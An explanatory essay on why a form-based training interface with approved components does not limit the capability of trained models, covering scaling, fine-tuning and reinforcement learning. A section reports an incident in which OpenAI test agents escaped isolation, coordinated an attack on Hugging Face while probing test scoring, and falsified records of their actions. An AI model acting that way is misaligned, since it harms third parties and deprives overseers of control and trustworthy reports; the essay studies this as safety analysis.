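# Why a declarative training interface does not bound the capability of the trained model

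## What a declarative training interface is and what it restricts

A declarative training interface is a software tool that trains machine learning models from a description. The user, who may be a person or another AI system, fills in a fixed set of fields, such as the kind of model, its size, its training data and its objective. Each field accepts only values from a permitted list. The tool then runs the training and returns the trained model, so the user never writes training code.

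Engineers built the early tools of this kind so that people who cannot program could use machine learning. When AI systems train other AI systems, a form with approved fields is also much safer in several respects than free access to code and computers, but it does not guarantee that the resulting models are safe.

### Models, tokens and training

A machine learning model is a function that takes an input, such as a passage of text, and computes an output, such as a prediction of the next word. A long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, determines which function it is. Training usually starts from random parameters and repeats one cycle many times. The training program runs a batch of examples through the model, measures the error with a formula called the loss (or objective), calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect that error, and adjusts each parameter slightly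 in the direction that reduces it. The rule for making these adjustments is called the optimizer. The trained model is the final function, stored as its weights.

Most language models share an architecture called the transformer. It works on tokens, which are short units of text such as a word, part of a word or, in the record of a chess game, a move. The transformer turns each token into a list of numbers, whose length is the model's width, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention moves information between tokens, and a small network then reworks each token's list separately. In a standard transformer of width *d*, each layer needs four tables of *d* × *d* parameters for attention and two tables of *d* × 4*d* for the small network. A stack of *L* layers therefore holds about 12 × *L* × *d*² parameters. The model in *Inkling* (2026), from the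 American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, has 975 billion parameters, though only 41 billion are active at a time.

Language models learn mainly by next-token prediction. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the average, over the whole dataset, of

−log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁),

where *x*ₜ is the token that really came next. The loss is low when the model gave high probability to what the text went on to contain. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers, and so developers can use enormous quantities of it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run uses, in units called FLOP (floating-point operations). It grows with both the number of parameters and the number of tokens.

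Developers can also fine-tune an already trained model, called the base model, by training it further on a smaller dataset. This usually costs far less than training from scratch because it builds on what the base model has already learned.

### From training code to a form

An engineer who writes training code specifies every step and can change any line. *Declarative Machine Learning Systems* (Molino and Ré, 2021) defines a declarative system as one that separates what a machine learning system should do from how it does it. The user declares the task and the structure of the data, and the system turns that declaration into a working training pipeline. The paper compares this to SQL, the language for querying databases. An analyst can ask for last month's sales in SQL without knowing how the database stores or searches its records. Libraries that only shorten training code are not declarative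 in this sense, because the developer still writes the program. For example, Keras saves developers from implementing layers, and PyTorch Lightning saves them from writing a training loop that runs on many machines.

Molino and Ré each built a declarative system. Molino's is Ludwig, an open-source tool from Uber. A Ludwig configuration has five parts: the inputs, the outputs, a "combiner" that merges the inputs, the preprocessing, and training settings such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the model). Few of these settings are required. A user who names a text column as the input and a category column as the output gets a text classifier, with defaults for everything else. The user can switch from one image-processing architecture to another by changing one word.

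Molino, Dudin and Miryala (2019), in *Ludwig*, counted the lines needed to implement four standard models. For an image classifier, public implementations averaged about 1,250 lines in TensorFlow, 780 in Keras and 480 in PyTorch. The Ludwig configuration took 9 lines, or 61 with every setting written out. They acknowledge that this is a rough measure, but the gap is large enough to remain even if the counts are quite inaccurate.

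Ludwig uses a registry, a dictionary that maps names to code. When "resnet" appears in a configuration, Ludwig looks up the name and runs the matching code. Approved components can work in much the same way. They are the architectures, objectives, optimizers and datasets on the interface's list of permitted values. But Ludwig lets users add their own components to the registry, and an interface used as a safety measure would have to prevent that.

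Ré's system Overton, which Apple used in production, takes even the choice of architecture away from the user. In *Overton*, Ré, Niu and colleagues (2019) describe how an engineer supplies a schema, which lists the inputs and tasks, and a data file, which holds the examples and labels. Overton then picks the architecture and settings by automated search. Its designers wanted to stop engineers from using toolkits like TensorFlow or selecting architectures by hand, an approach they called radical. Engineers instead improved their products by editing data. This does not seem to have reduced quality much, since the paper reports that errors fell by a factor of 1.7 to 2.9 compared with the existing production systems.

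A hosted service can also offer a declarative training interface over the internet. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job* documents a request in which the user names a base model from a list of four, an uploaded file of training examples, and a method. The method can be supervised (imitate the example answers), preference-based (learn from better and worse answers) or reinforcement (produce answers and learn from their scores). The user can also set a few options, such as the number of passes over the data and the random seed. The completed request is a specification, and OpenAI does the rest on its own machines.

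OpenAI is shutting the service down. In May 2026 it closed the service to organizations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July to those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On January 6, 2027 it will stop taking new jobs from the remaining customers. Models that customers have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models. The service is still a useful example because one page of documentation covers the whole contract between user and trainer.

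Tinker, from Thinking Machines Lab, is also a hosted training service, but it is not a declarative interface. According to the company's *What is Tinker?*, the user writes a training loop that runs on an ordinary computer and sends the company's cluster instructions to compute gradients (the direction in which to nudge each parameter), update the weights and sample text. The company manages the hardware. *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the same division of work, with the data, code, loss and rewards all on the user's side. The user can pick a common loss by name, as in a declarative interface, but can also write any differentiable loss and train on that instead, as *Loss Functions* explains. Tinker thus handles the distributed computing but, unlike a declarative interface, leaves the user free to decide how training works.

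### Two specifications

The table below shows two requests to a hypothetical interface that trains transformers from scratch. Every value in the table is on the interface's approved lists.

| Field | Specification A | Specification B |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Transformer | Transformer |
| Layers | 12 | 80 |
| Width | 768 | 8,192 |
| Objective | Next-token prediction | Next-token prediction |
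| Optimizer | Interface default | Interface default |
| Training data | 3 billion tokens of chess games | 15 trillion tokens of broad text |
| All other fields | Identical | Identical |

The formula above gives about 85 million parameters for specification A and about 64 billion for specification B. B also needs roughly four million times as much training compute. A reviewer comparing the two requests would see two different size settings and a different dataset, but nothing irregular, because every entry is a permitted value. Yet A is a request for a program that predicts chess moves, while B is a request for a general-purpose language model, which can be dangerous.

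### What the interface does restrict

The interface's most important restriction is on code. Users supply only values, and the interface's maintainers wrote all of the instructions that run. Users therefore cannot add code that copies files, starts other programs or tampers with logs.

Real services sometimes accept user code. In reinforcement fine-tuning, a user can upload a grader, a short Python function that scores the model's answers. OpenAI's *Graders* requires the code to be smaller than 256 kB and limits it to two minutes of running time, 2 GB of memory and 1 GB of disk space, with no network access. These limits contain the code quite well, but they don't restrict what the model learns from the scores, and a three-line grader can reward almost any behaviour that a program can recognize.

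An interface can also keep training runs off the network. A run has to read its dataset and write its weights, and neither requires an outside connection. An AI system that requests a model through such an interface cannot use the run to contact other machines, download unapproved data or send the weights elsewhere. This restriction applies only to the training run and does not determine what the trained model can access once it is deployed.

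The interface also restricts new training algorithms. A fixed list of objectives and optimizers excludes any method the maintainers have not added, and the structure of the form can exclude more. Molino and colleagues concede that generative adversarial networks, in which two models train against each other, fit Ludwig awkwardly. Reinforcement learning that collects data from a live environment was outside its scope, and a user who wanted it would have to write the surrounding program. Molino and colleagues treat this as a shortcoming to fix, but an operator worried about safety might prefer to keep the restriction, because an AI system that discovered a far more efficient way to train models could not test it through the form.

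Finally, an interface can rule out undocumented runs, whereas someone who runs private code on a private cluster can choose which records to keep. Every job that OpenAI accepts produces a record of the organization, base model, training file, method, seed, creation and completion times, and number of tokens processed. Repeating a job with the same seed and settings should give the same result, with rare exceptions, so an auditor with the file could check what happened.

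### Why this appeals as a way to automate AI development

These restrictions matter most when the user is an AI system. 智东西's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a demonstration in which Inkling 2 Small, a model that Thinking Machines Lab released in November 2026, wrote its own evaluations, prepared data, compared training plans, corrected mistakes and fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B. The job took 4 hours and 17 minutes and cost $426. The fine-tuned model's prediction error on unseen data was about 15% lower than the base model's. An AI agent with enough access to code to do this can also use that access for many other things. A declarative interface restricts the agent to making requests that people can read, limit or turn down.

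*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, provides a theoretical basis for this arrangement. Drexler argues that very advanced AI need not arrive as a single agent that rewrites itself. AI research consists of tasks, such as designing architectures, running tests and collecting feedback. If AI can automate human tasks one at a time, it can automate these too, and each advance can help produce the next without any system modifying itself. Drexler calls the result "comprehensive AI services", which include the development of new services.

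Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system takes in a text, outputs a text and stops. It may draw on deep knowledge of history or chemistry, but its task is bounded and episodic, and efficient optimization would direct all of its computation at that task. Drexler says the same of the process that builds translation systems, which is also a service with a beginning and an end and doesn't need long-term goals. He also wants to keep the developer separate from the product, so that people can test a stable product before they deploy it.

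With a declarative training interface, a user submits a request, the service runs a training job, and the user gets back a model. No part of the service needs to plan beyond the current job or have goals for the outside world.

Only the training job is bounded. The weights persist after the run ends, and whoever holds them can prompt the model, fine-tune it or connect it to other software. Drexler sees "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he accepts that a comprehensive set of services would include building unaligned agents, meaning agents whose goals conflict with human ones. His list of points at which developers can constrain an AI system includes the information that goes in, the size of the model and the loss function. Someone still has to set limits at those points, because putting "transformer" or "broad text" on a list of approved values does not set them.

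### From approved parts to safe models

The safety claim for a declarative training interface comes down to a short inference:

1. Every part of every permitted specification is an approved component or an approved value.
2. Therefore, every trained model that the interface produces is safe.

A specification is a tuple *s* = (*a*, *o*, *p*, *d*, *n*) of architecture, objective, optimizer, dataset and size, and *T*(*s*) is the model that training produces from it. The interface checks that *a* is on the list of approved architectures, *o* on the list of approved objectives, and so on. These checks depend only on *s*, so the interface can finish them before *T*(*s*) exists. To conclude that *T*(*s*) is safe, the argument also needs the premise that training on approved parts always yields a safe model, which the approval process does not establish.

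A trained model can be dangerous because of its capability or its disposition. Its capability is what it can do when someone prompts, fine-tunes or equips it to do so. Its disposition is what it tends to do when nobody has asked for that behaviour. Bounding capability means guaranteeing that, for some stated ceiling *c*, every permitted specification *s* produces a model *T*(*s*) with capability at most *c*. An interface could in principle offer that guarantee, but a list of approved components does not.

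Some properties pass from parts to wholes. If no component can open a network connection or create new code, then no combination of components can open a network connection. That argument works because it concerns the instructions that run during training, all of which the maintainers wrote in advance. But nobody wrote the learned function, which results from the interaction between the data, the objective and the number of parameters. Inspecting each of these separately is a poor guide to what the combination will produce.

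A training specification also defines much less than an SQL query does. The query defines exactly what counts as a correct answer, so the analyst can safely ignore how the database finds it. The specification "tokens in, next token out", by contrast, fits a chess predictor and a general language model equally well. Ré and colleagues describe Overton's schema as defining what the model computes, but it does so only by naming the inputs, outputs and tasks. They report that teams used the same schema in different applications and even different languages, and that only the supervision (the labelled examples) differed. This was convenient for Apple, but it makes it very hard to judge a model by its declaration.

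Testing every model that users can specify is impractical even for a modest interface. With 5 architectures, 4 objectives, 3 optimizers, 50 datasets and 20 sizes, an operator can approve the parts in 82 decisions, but the parts combine into 60,000 specifications, each of which yields a different model to train and evaluate. If users may also mix datasets, there are more than a quadrillion possible mixtures, even before counting the choice of size. An operator could sensibly offer very few options, or test only the largest models and argue that the smaller ones are weaker, but the safety would then come from the tests and the cap on size, and approving the parts would add little.

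Specifications A and B both pass every check, because the checks cover only the parts and every part is approved. If the model trained from A can do little besides predict chess moves, and the model trained from B can help someone do serious harm, then approving the parts does not ensure that a model is safe.

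## An approved specification that yields a dangerous model

Specification B closely resembles Llama 3 70B, which Meta released in 2024 with the same number of layers and width and about as much training text. Llama 3 70B is fairly weak by the standards of late 2026. Developers have since published recipes for much stronger models, and nearly everything in them would fit in the fields of a form. A guarantee about every permitted specification fails if one of them produces a dangerous model, so these recipes are the best place to look for a counterexample.

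### From GPT-2 to Llama 3

*Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) describes GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 GB of text from about 8 million web pages. GPT-2 had 48 layers, a width of 1,600 and about 1.5 billion parameters. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) presents its successor, GPT-3, which had 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and about 175 billion parameters, and was trained on 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 kept GPT-2's design except that some layers attend only to nearby tokens. On a form, GPT-3 would differ from GPT-2 mostly in its larger layer count, width and dataset.

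The change in ability was much greater than the change in design. GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Brown and colleagues also trained smaller versions on the same data, which isolates the effect of size. The 13-billion-parameter version got two-digit sums right only about half the time and failed at nearly all harder arithmetic. The full model got every two-digit addition right, and 80% of three-digit ones. It also wrote short news articles that readers could tell from human ones only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

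*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters, 126 layers and a width of 16,384. Meta's engineers chose a standard transformer over a newer design because it trains more stably, and they made only small changes to the architecture of Llama 2, such as a larger vocabulary. They credit the improvement over Llama 2 mainly to better and more varied data and to larger scale. Llama 2 was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, and the largest Llama 3 model on 15.6 trillion. A user could specify the mixture of those 15.6 trillion tokens by entering four percentages: about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages.

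Training such a model is still a hard engineering job. In one 54-day period, Meta's run stopped 466 times, mostly because hardware failed. With a declarative training interface, the operator handles those failures, which removes one of the obstacles that keep most users from training a model this large.

### Recent open-weight recipes

Many developers now publish their models' weights along with a technical report. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) says that the Chinese company Alibaba doubled its training text from 18 to 36 trillion tokens while changing the architecture of its standard models only slightly. The largest Qwen3 model, like most recent large models, is a "mixture of experts". Each layer has many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them, so the model can store a great deal without using all of its parameters on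 every token.

The Chinese company DeepSeek departed further from the standard design. The largest model in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. The table below sorts its main design choices by how a declarative training interface could express them.

| Choice in DeepSeek-V4-Pro | How an interface could carry it |
|---|---|
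| 61 layers, width 7,168 | Numbers |
| 384 experts per layer, 6 active for each token, plus one shared by all | Numbers |
| 33 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics and long documents | Dataset names and proportions |
| Muon optimizer for most parameters, AdamW for the rest | Names |
| Learning rate that peaks at 0.0002 and ends at 0.00002 | Numbers |
| Training passages that grow from about 4,000 to 1 million tokens | A schedule of numbers |
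| Two new forms of compressed attention | Names, once the maintainers have written the code |
| New connections between layers | A name, once the maintainers have written the code |
| A fix that switches on when the loss suddenly jumps | No field; part of the service |
| Custom low-level code for the chips | No field; part of the service |

A user could not have requested the last four items before somebody at DeepSeek invented them, so the restriction on new algorithms has some value. But once the code exists, the maintainers can add it to the interface, and it becomes an approved component like any other.

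The new attention methods mainly save money. With a million tokens of input, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% as much arithmetic for each new token as its predecessor, and 10% as much memory for attention to store earlier tokens. This makes very long tasks affordable, which matters for agents. An interface without these methods could still be used to train a strong model, but running that model on long inputs would cost several times as much.

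DeepSeek also released a smaller model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters and 32 trillion tokens of training text. The two models' training set-ups differ only in some of their values, so comparing the models comes close to testing what the size fields do. Before any later training, the small model scored 30 and the large one 55 on Simple-QA Verified, a test of factual recall. They scored 70 and 77 on short programming problems, and almost the same as each other on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. Increasing size seems to improve knowledge much faster than this kind of reasoning.

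Capability does not depend on parameter count alone. The smaller V4 model beats the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2 on most tests with fewer than half as many parameters. DeepSeek credits improvements in architecture, data and training together, so it is hard to say how much the architecture contributed. This uncertainty hardly affects the safety claim, because an interface could offer all three improvements.

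A few training steps are hard to express in a form with fixed fields. The South Korean model in *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) took about 2.3% of its starting parameters from the previous generation, the portion that carried over to the new architecture. Its developers also merged saved copies of the model during training. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) similarly describes training versions of a model on different data mixtures and combining their weights. To support these steps, the form would need fields that accept trained models as inputs and a named operation for combining them. Maintainers could add these quite easily, or leave them out and accept some loss of quality.

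Most of these reports are incomplete. Instella, which presents a "fully open" model, notes that most open-weight releases keep the training text or parts of the recipe private. An outsider therefore cannot copy DeepSeek-V4 today by filling in a form. But what is missing is mostly the content of the data field, which an operator with a good dataset of its own can supply.

### Why predicting text teaches skills that nobody listed

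The objective field in these recipes contains little more than "next-token prediction", and the data field lists "web pages" or "code". Neither field lists arithmetic, persuasion or hacking, but models learn such skills because those skills help them predict the text.

Suppose the training text contains the question "What is 412 plus 359?" followed by the answer. A model that has learned only that two three-digit numbers add up to something between 200 and 1,998 can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the 1,799 possible answers. Its loss on the answer, treated as a single token, is −log(1/1,799), or about 7.5. A model that can add assigns nearly all its probability to 771, and its loss is close to zero. Training therefore favours changes that make the model better at addition, even though nobody specified that it should learn to add.

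A model could also lower its loss by memorizing sums. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for the three-digit problems in their test and found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions, far too few to explain the model's accuracy. But GPT-3 had not learned the full method either, since it got only about a quarter of four-digit additions right and 9% of five-digit ones. Training for prediction reinforces any pattern that works on the training text, including partial methods and shortcuts, so the resulting skills are uneven and hard to forecast from the specification.

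The same arithmetic suggests why scale matters so much. If one token in a million is the answer to such a sum, learning to add lowers the average loss by only 0.0000075. Learning spelling, grammar and common facts lowers it far more, so a small model uses its limited parameters for those. A larger model trained on more text also has room for the many skills that each help predict only a few tokens.

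Broad training text is largely a record of people doing things. Programmers report faults and then post the repair, and scientists describe an experiment before giving its result. In a fraudster's emails to a victim, the next message depends on what the victim has revealed and what the fraudster wants. A model that tracks both will predict that message better than one that has learned only the vocabulary of fraud. Good prediction therefore requires some representation of what people believe and intend, and of how they plan and persuade. The resulting skill also applies to people outside the training text, so a user can later prompt the model to write a new message to a new victim.

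Training data increasingly includes records of AI systems as well. DeepSeek filtered mass-produced, automatically generated pages out of its web data but added "agentic data", which records software agents carrying out tasks, to improve the model's programming ability. To predict the next step in such a record, a model has to work out what a competent agent would do.

Removing a subject from the data does not reliably prevent this kind of learning. Radford and colleagues tried to exclude non-English web pages from GPT-2's data, and a later check found only 10 MB of French. GPT-2 could still translate French into English, badly but well enough to surprise them.

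### Requesting the later stages of training

A model trained only on next-token prediction continues whatever text it receives, so it may answer a question with more questions. Developers usually begin by fine-tuning it on examples of instructions and good answers. The objective is still next-token prediction, and only the base model and the dataset change. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combined such examples with training on human ratings. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The smaller model was much better at using its knowledge in the way people wanted, although it had no more knowledge than GPT-3.

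Reinforcement learning can go beyond the examples. The model attempts a problem several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better attempts more likely. In the method that DeepSeek uses, called GRPO, the adjustment for attempt *i* is proportional to

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the scores) / (standard deviation of the scores),

where *r*ᵢ is the attempt's score. If two of eight attempts are correct and each correct one scores 1, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each correct attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody has to show the model how to solve the problem, since the grader only needs to recognize a right answer.

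The gains can be very large. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues applied this method to a base model with no worked examples, using simple rules to check the final answer and the format. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. Alibaba's team raised its largest Qwen3 model's score on the same competition from 70% to 85% with 3,995 graded problems and 170 training steps. That dataset is tiny compared with those used in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, and a reviewer could easily take it for a minor request.

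The first stage still has to produce a model that sometimes succeeds. If all eight attempts at a problem fail, every score equals the mean, so every adjustment is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. DeepSeek's base model was already right about one time in six, which gave the method plenty of successes to reinforce.

A user can specify all of this in a form by naming a base model, a set of problems, a grader and the number of attempts. OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted requests very much like that. Training an agent also requires an environment in which it can act, such as a simulated computer. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of these at once and offers its engineers four types, and *DeepSeek-V4* notes that switching between them takes a single parameter change. An interface could list approved environments in the same way. An interface that listed none would be a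 real restriction, because it would rule out this kind of training.

DeepSeek used to mix several kinds of reinforcement learning in one stage, and it now trains separate specialists in mathematics, coding, agent work and other fields. It then trains a single model to imitate more than ten of them by minimizing

∑ *w*ᵢ · *D*(π ‖ πᵢ),

where π is the new model, πᵢ is specialist *i*, *w*ᵢ is the weight given to that specialist, and *D* measures how far apart two models' predictions are. The developers of Solar Open 2 combined twelve specialists by the same method. On a form this would be a list of models with a number beside each. It also means that a user can build a strong model through a chain of modest requests, provided that the interface accepts its own earlier products as base models.

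The share of today's capability that comes from these later stages varies by task, and seems largest where a program can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of progress sped up around when the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in coding and mathematics. Knowledge depends more on the first stage. After all of its later training, the smaller DeepSeek-V4 model still knows less than the larger one, although it matches the larger model on reasoning tasks if it gets more time to think.

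### What the strongest models can do

The strongest models of late 2026 have abilities that their developers consider too dangerous to offer without restrictions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. To get Mythos, an organization must work in cybersecurity or biomedical research and apply for access. Both products have the same abilities, which training put into the weights, but they differ in what Anthropic lets people do with them.

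Anthropic was more cautious about the first Mythos model. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the company at first believed that no existing safeguards were sufficient, so it gave access to only a handful of organizations. Less than three months later, in June 2026, it released a public version with safeguards. The initial restriction is indirect evidence of danger, since commercial and legal concerns can also influence such decisions. But Anthropic was turning away paying customers, which makes its concern about safeguards easier to believe.

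More direct measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. It is an estimate of how long human experts need for tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on timing experts on tasks mostly in software. In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Newsroom America reports that METR's original measurements showed the horizon doubling about every four months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added tasks that take people far longer and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Many harmful projects, including a serious attack on a computer network, consist of long technical tasks.

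The same models remain weak in other respects. METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, Newsroom America reports. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These failures are reassuring about some kinds of work, but much less so about hacking, where an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attempt has worked.

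In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, which are models running in a loop with tools, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of them on a cybersecurity test, each supposedly isolated from the rest. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in the attack. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) puts the number that communicated in the thousands, but Wijk and colleagues worked from the messages themselves. The agents were trying to learn how the test was scored, in many cases because their own task was impossible.

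The agents' organization was as impressive as their technical skill. One agent acted as coordinator and sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Others delegated parts of their work, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that could make them fail their own task, to gain information for the group. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the record of their own actions. Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this, so the incident is also evidence about their disposition. It is hard to dismiss as evidence of capability because the target was a real organization that had not agreed to take part in a test.

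### Unpublished recipes

Anthropic and OpenAI have not published the recipes for these models, so one could object that the dangerous models may depend on secret components that no list of standard components would include. On this view, the open recipes show only that standard components produce weaker models.

The secrets do seem to be valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the investigators had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up its research. The company described the redactions as removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) discusses one likely kind of secret, the improvements in algorithms and architecture that Anthropic has called "compute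 multipliers". In Cotra's account, a model's overall capability depends on the product of these multipliers and the training compute. A secret technique with a multiplier of four would then give the same result as an ordinary recipe with four times the compute. It would reduce the compute needed to train a dangerous model, but other developers could still reach the same level with standard parts and more compute. This is a simplification, since some techniques may allow things that extra compute cannot.

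DeepSeek estimates that its strongest model, which is open, trails the best closed models by about 3 to 6 months on reasoning. In the company's own tests of agent work, it does better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 and approaches Claude Opus 4.5. If hacking skill follows the same pattern, developers with openly documented recipes will match a restricted model within about half a year of its appearance. The lag could be longer for hacking, because reasoning benchmarks do not measure hacking skill directly.

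A laboratory that wants AI systems to carry out its research would build a declarative training interface for its own use, and it would put its own best architectures, optimizers and datasets on the approved lists. Outsiders may not know what these parts are, but the laboratory can name each one because it has already written the code. One of the many permitted specifications would then describe the laboratory's strongest existing model.

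The laboratory could leave its best parts off the lists. The interface would then train weaker models for the same budget, but a user with a larger budget could make up much of the difference unless the laboratory also capped model size.

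## What the architecture leaves open

Even if the laboratory's interface offered only the plain transformer that OpenAI used for GPT-2, that restriction would determine very little about the models users could train. The architecture and size fields together specify a family of functions, and training selects one of them.

### One family, many functions

Straight lines, *y* = *w*₀ + *w*₁*x*, are a simple family of functions. Fitting one to data always produces a line, but its slope and height depend on the data. A transformer has millions or billions of adjustable numbers instead of two. At 16 bits per parameter, the 85 million parameters of specification A have 2 to the power of 1.36 billion possible settings. Most of these compute nonsense and many compute the same thing, but the range of possible training results is still enormous.

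Theory suggests that such families contain nearly every useful function. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, prove that any function a computer can calculate efficiently breaks down into a manageable number of small steps, each of which depends on only a few variables. A deep network with the same structure can approximate the function without becoming impractically large. However, training may not find a function even if the family contains it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can learn every such function from examples of its inputs and outputs. Which of the functions allowed by the architecture training actually produces therefore depends heavily on the data.

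Transformers can differ widely in what they can do. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a standard transformer, similar to Meta's Llama models, to judge chess moves. It had 16 layers, a width of 1,024 and 270 million parameters. For positions from 10 million human games, they had Stockfish 16, a leading chess program, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave 15.3 billion training examples. The trained model scores every legal move and plays the best one, without searching ahead. It reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95% of a set of chess puzzles, while GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a general text model from OpenAI, solved 67%. Unlike the chess model, GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct can also read and write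 prose.

Part of that difference comes from the vocabulary, since the chess model can output only a range of winning chances. *The Chess Transformer* (2020) avoids this complication by fine-tuning a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on games written out as text. The resulting model generates plausible chess moves. Biologists trained the GPT-2 architecture on protein sequences to make ProtGPT2, which proposes new proteins. On a form, these models could have the same architecture entry and different data entries.

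Even naming the dataset may not determine what a model learns. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on the same Lichess games in two formats, one with the moves before the final position and one with the final position first. After identical further training, the two models did about equally well on puzzles, but the position-first model was much better at judging which side was ahead. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and it seems to have forced the model to learn more about the board.

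### Where the content of the weights comes from

The weights are the output of a calculation with four inputs: the training code, the specification, the data and the random seed. This limits how much information they can contain. Let *K*(*x*) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs *x*. Then

*K*(weights) ≤ *K*(code) + *K*(specification) + *K*(data) + *K*(seed) + *c*,

where *c* is a small constant. The reason is simple. Instead of sending someone the weights, a developer could send the four inputs and let the recipient rerun the training. Finzi and colleagues state the general rule, *K*(*f*(*x*)) ≤ *K*(*x*) + *K*(*f*) + *c*, which holds for any deterministic calculation *f*.

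The table below gives rough upper limits for a run like specification B. The allowance for code is deliberately generous.

| Input | Size | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | One 64-bit number | 64 |
| Specification | 2,000 characters | 16,000 |
| Training code | 10 million characters | 80 million |
| Training data | 15 trillion tokens at 17 bits each | 250 trillion (2.5 × 10¹⁴) |

Seventeen bits are enough to pick one token from a vocabulary of about 131,000. Text is predictable, so compression would reduce the total considerably. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025) put the size of 15 trillion tokens at about 7 terabytes, or 5.6 × 10¹³ bits, which is less than a quarter of the uncompressed size at 17 bits per token. That is still about 3.5 billion times the size of the specification.

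A fine-tuning job also takes a base model as input, and its weights count toward the job's total input information along with the data. So do any graders or simulated environments the job uses. The specification lists each of these only by name, so a reviewer who reads all 2,000 characters of it sees the dataset's name but almost none of what the model will learn from the data.

### How many bits the weights store

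The weights cannot hold all of the data. At 16 bits per parameter, the 64 billion parameters of specification B take up about 10¹² bits, or 0.4% of the raw dataset. Researchers have measured how much of that space models can use, and most estimates fall between 2 and 4 bits per parameter.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented biographies, with birth dates, universities and employers chosen at random so that they could calculate how many bits a model needed to store the facts. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. With 1,000 appearances, the GPT-2, LLaMA and Mistral designs all came close to 2 bits, so the choice of architecture hardly mattered. Training data had a far larger effect. At 100 appearances per fact, models stored a twentieth as much useful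 knowledge when seven of every eight training tokens were junk.

Morris and colleagues found a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per parameter, by training hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They measured capacity with random token sequences, which a model can only memorize. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two results into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

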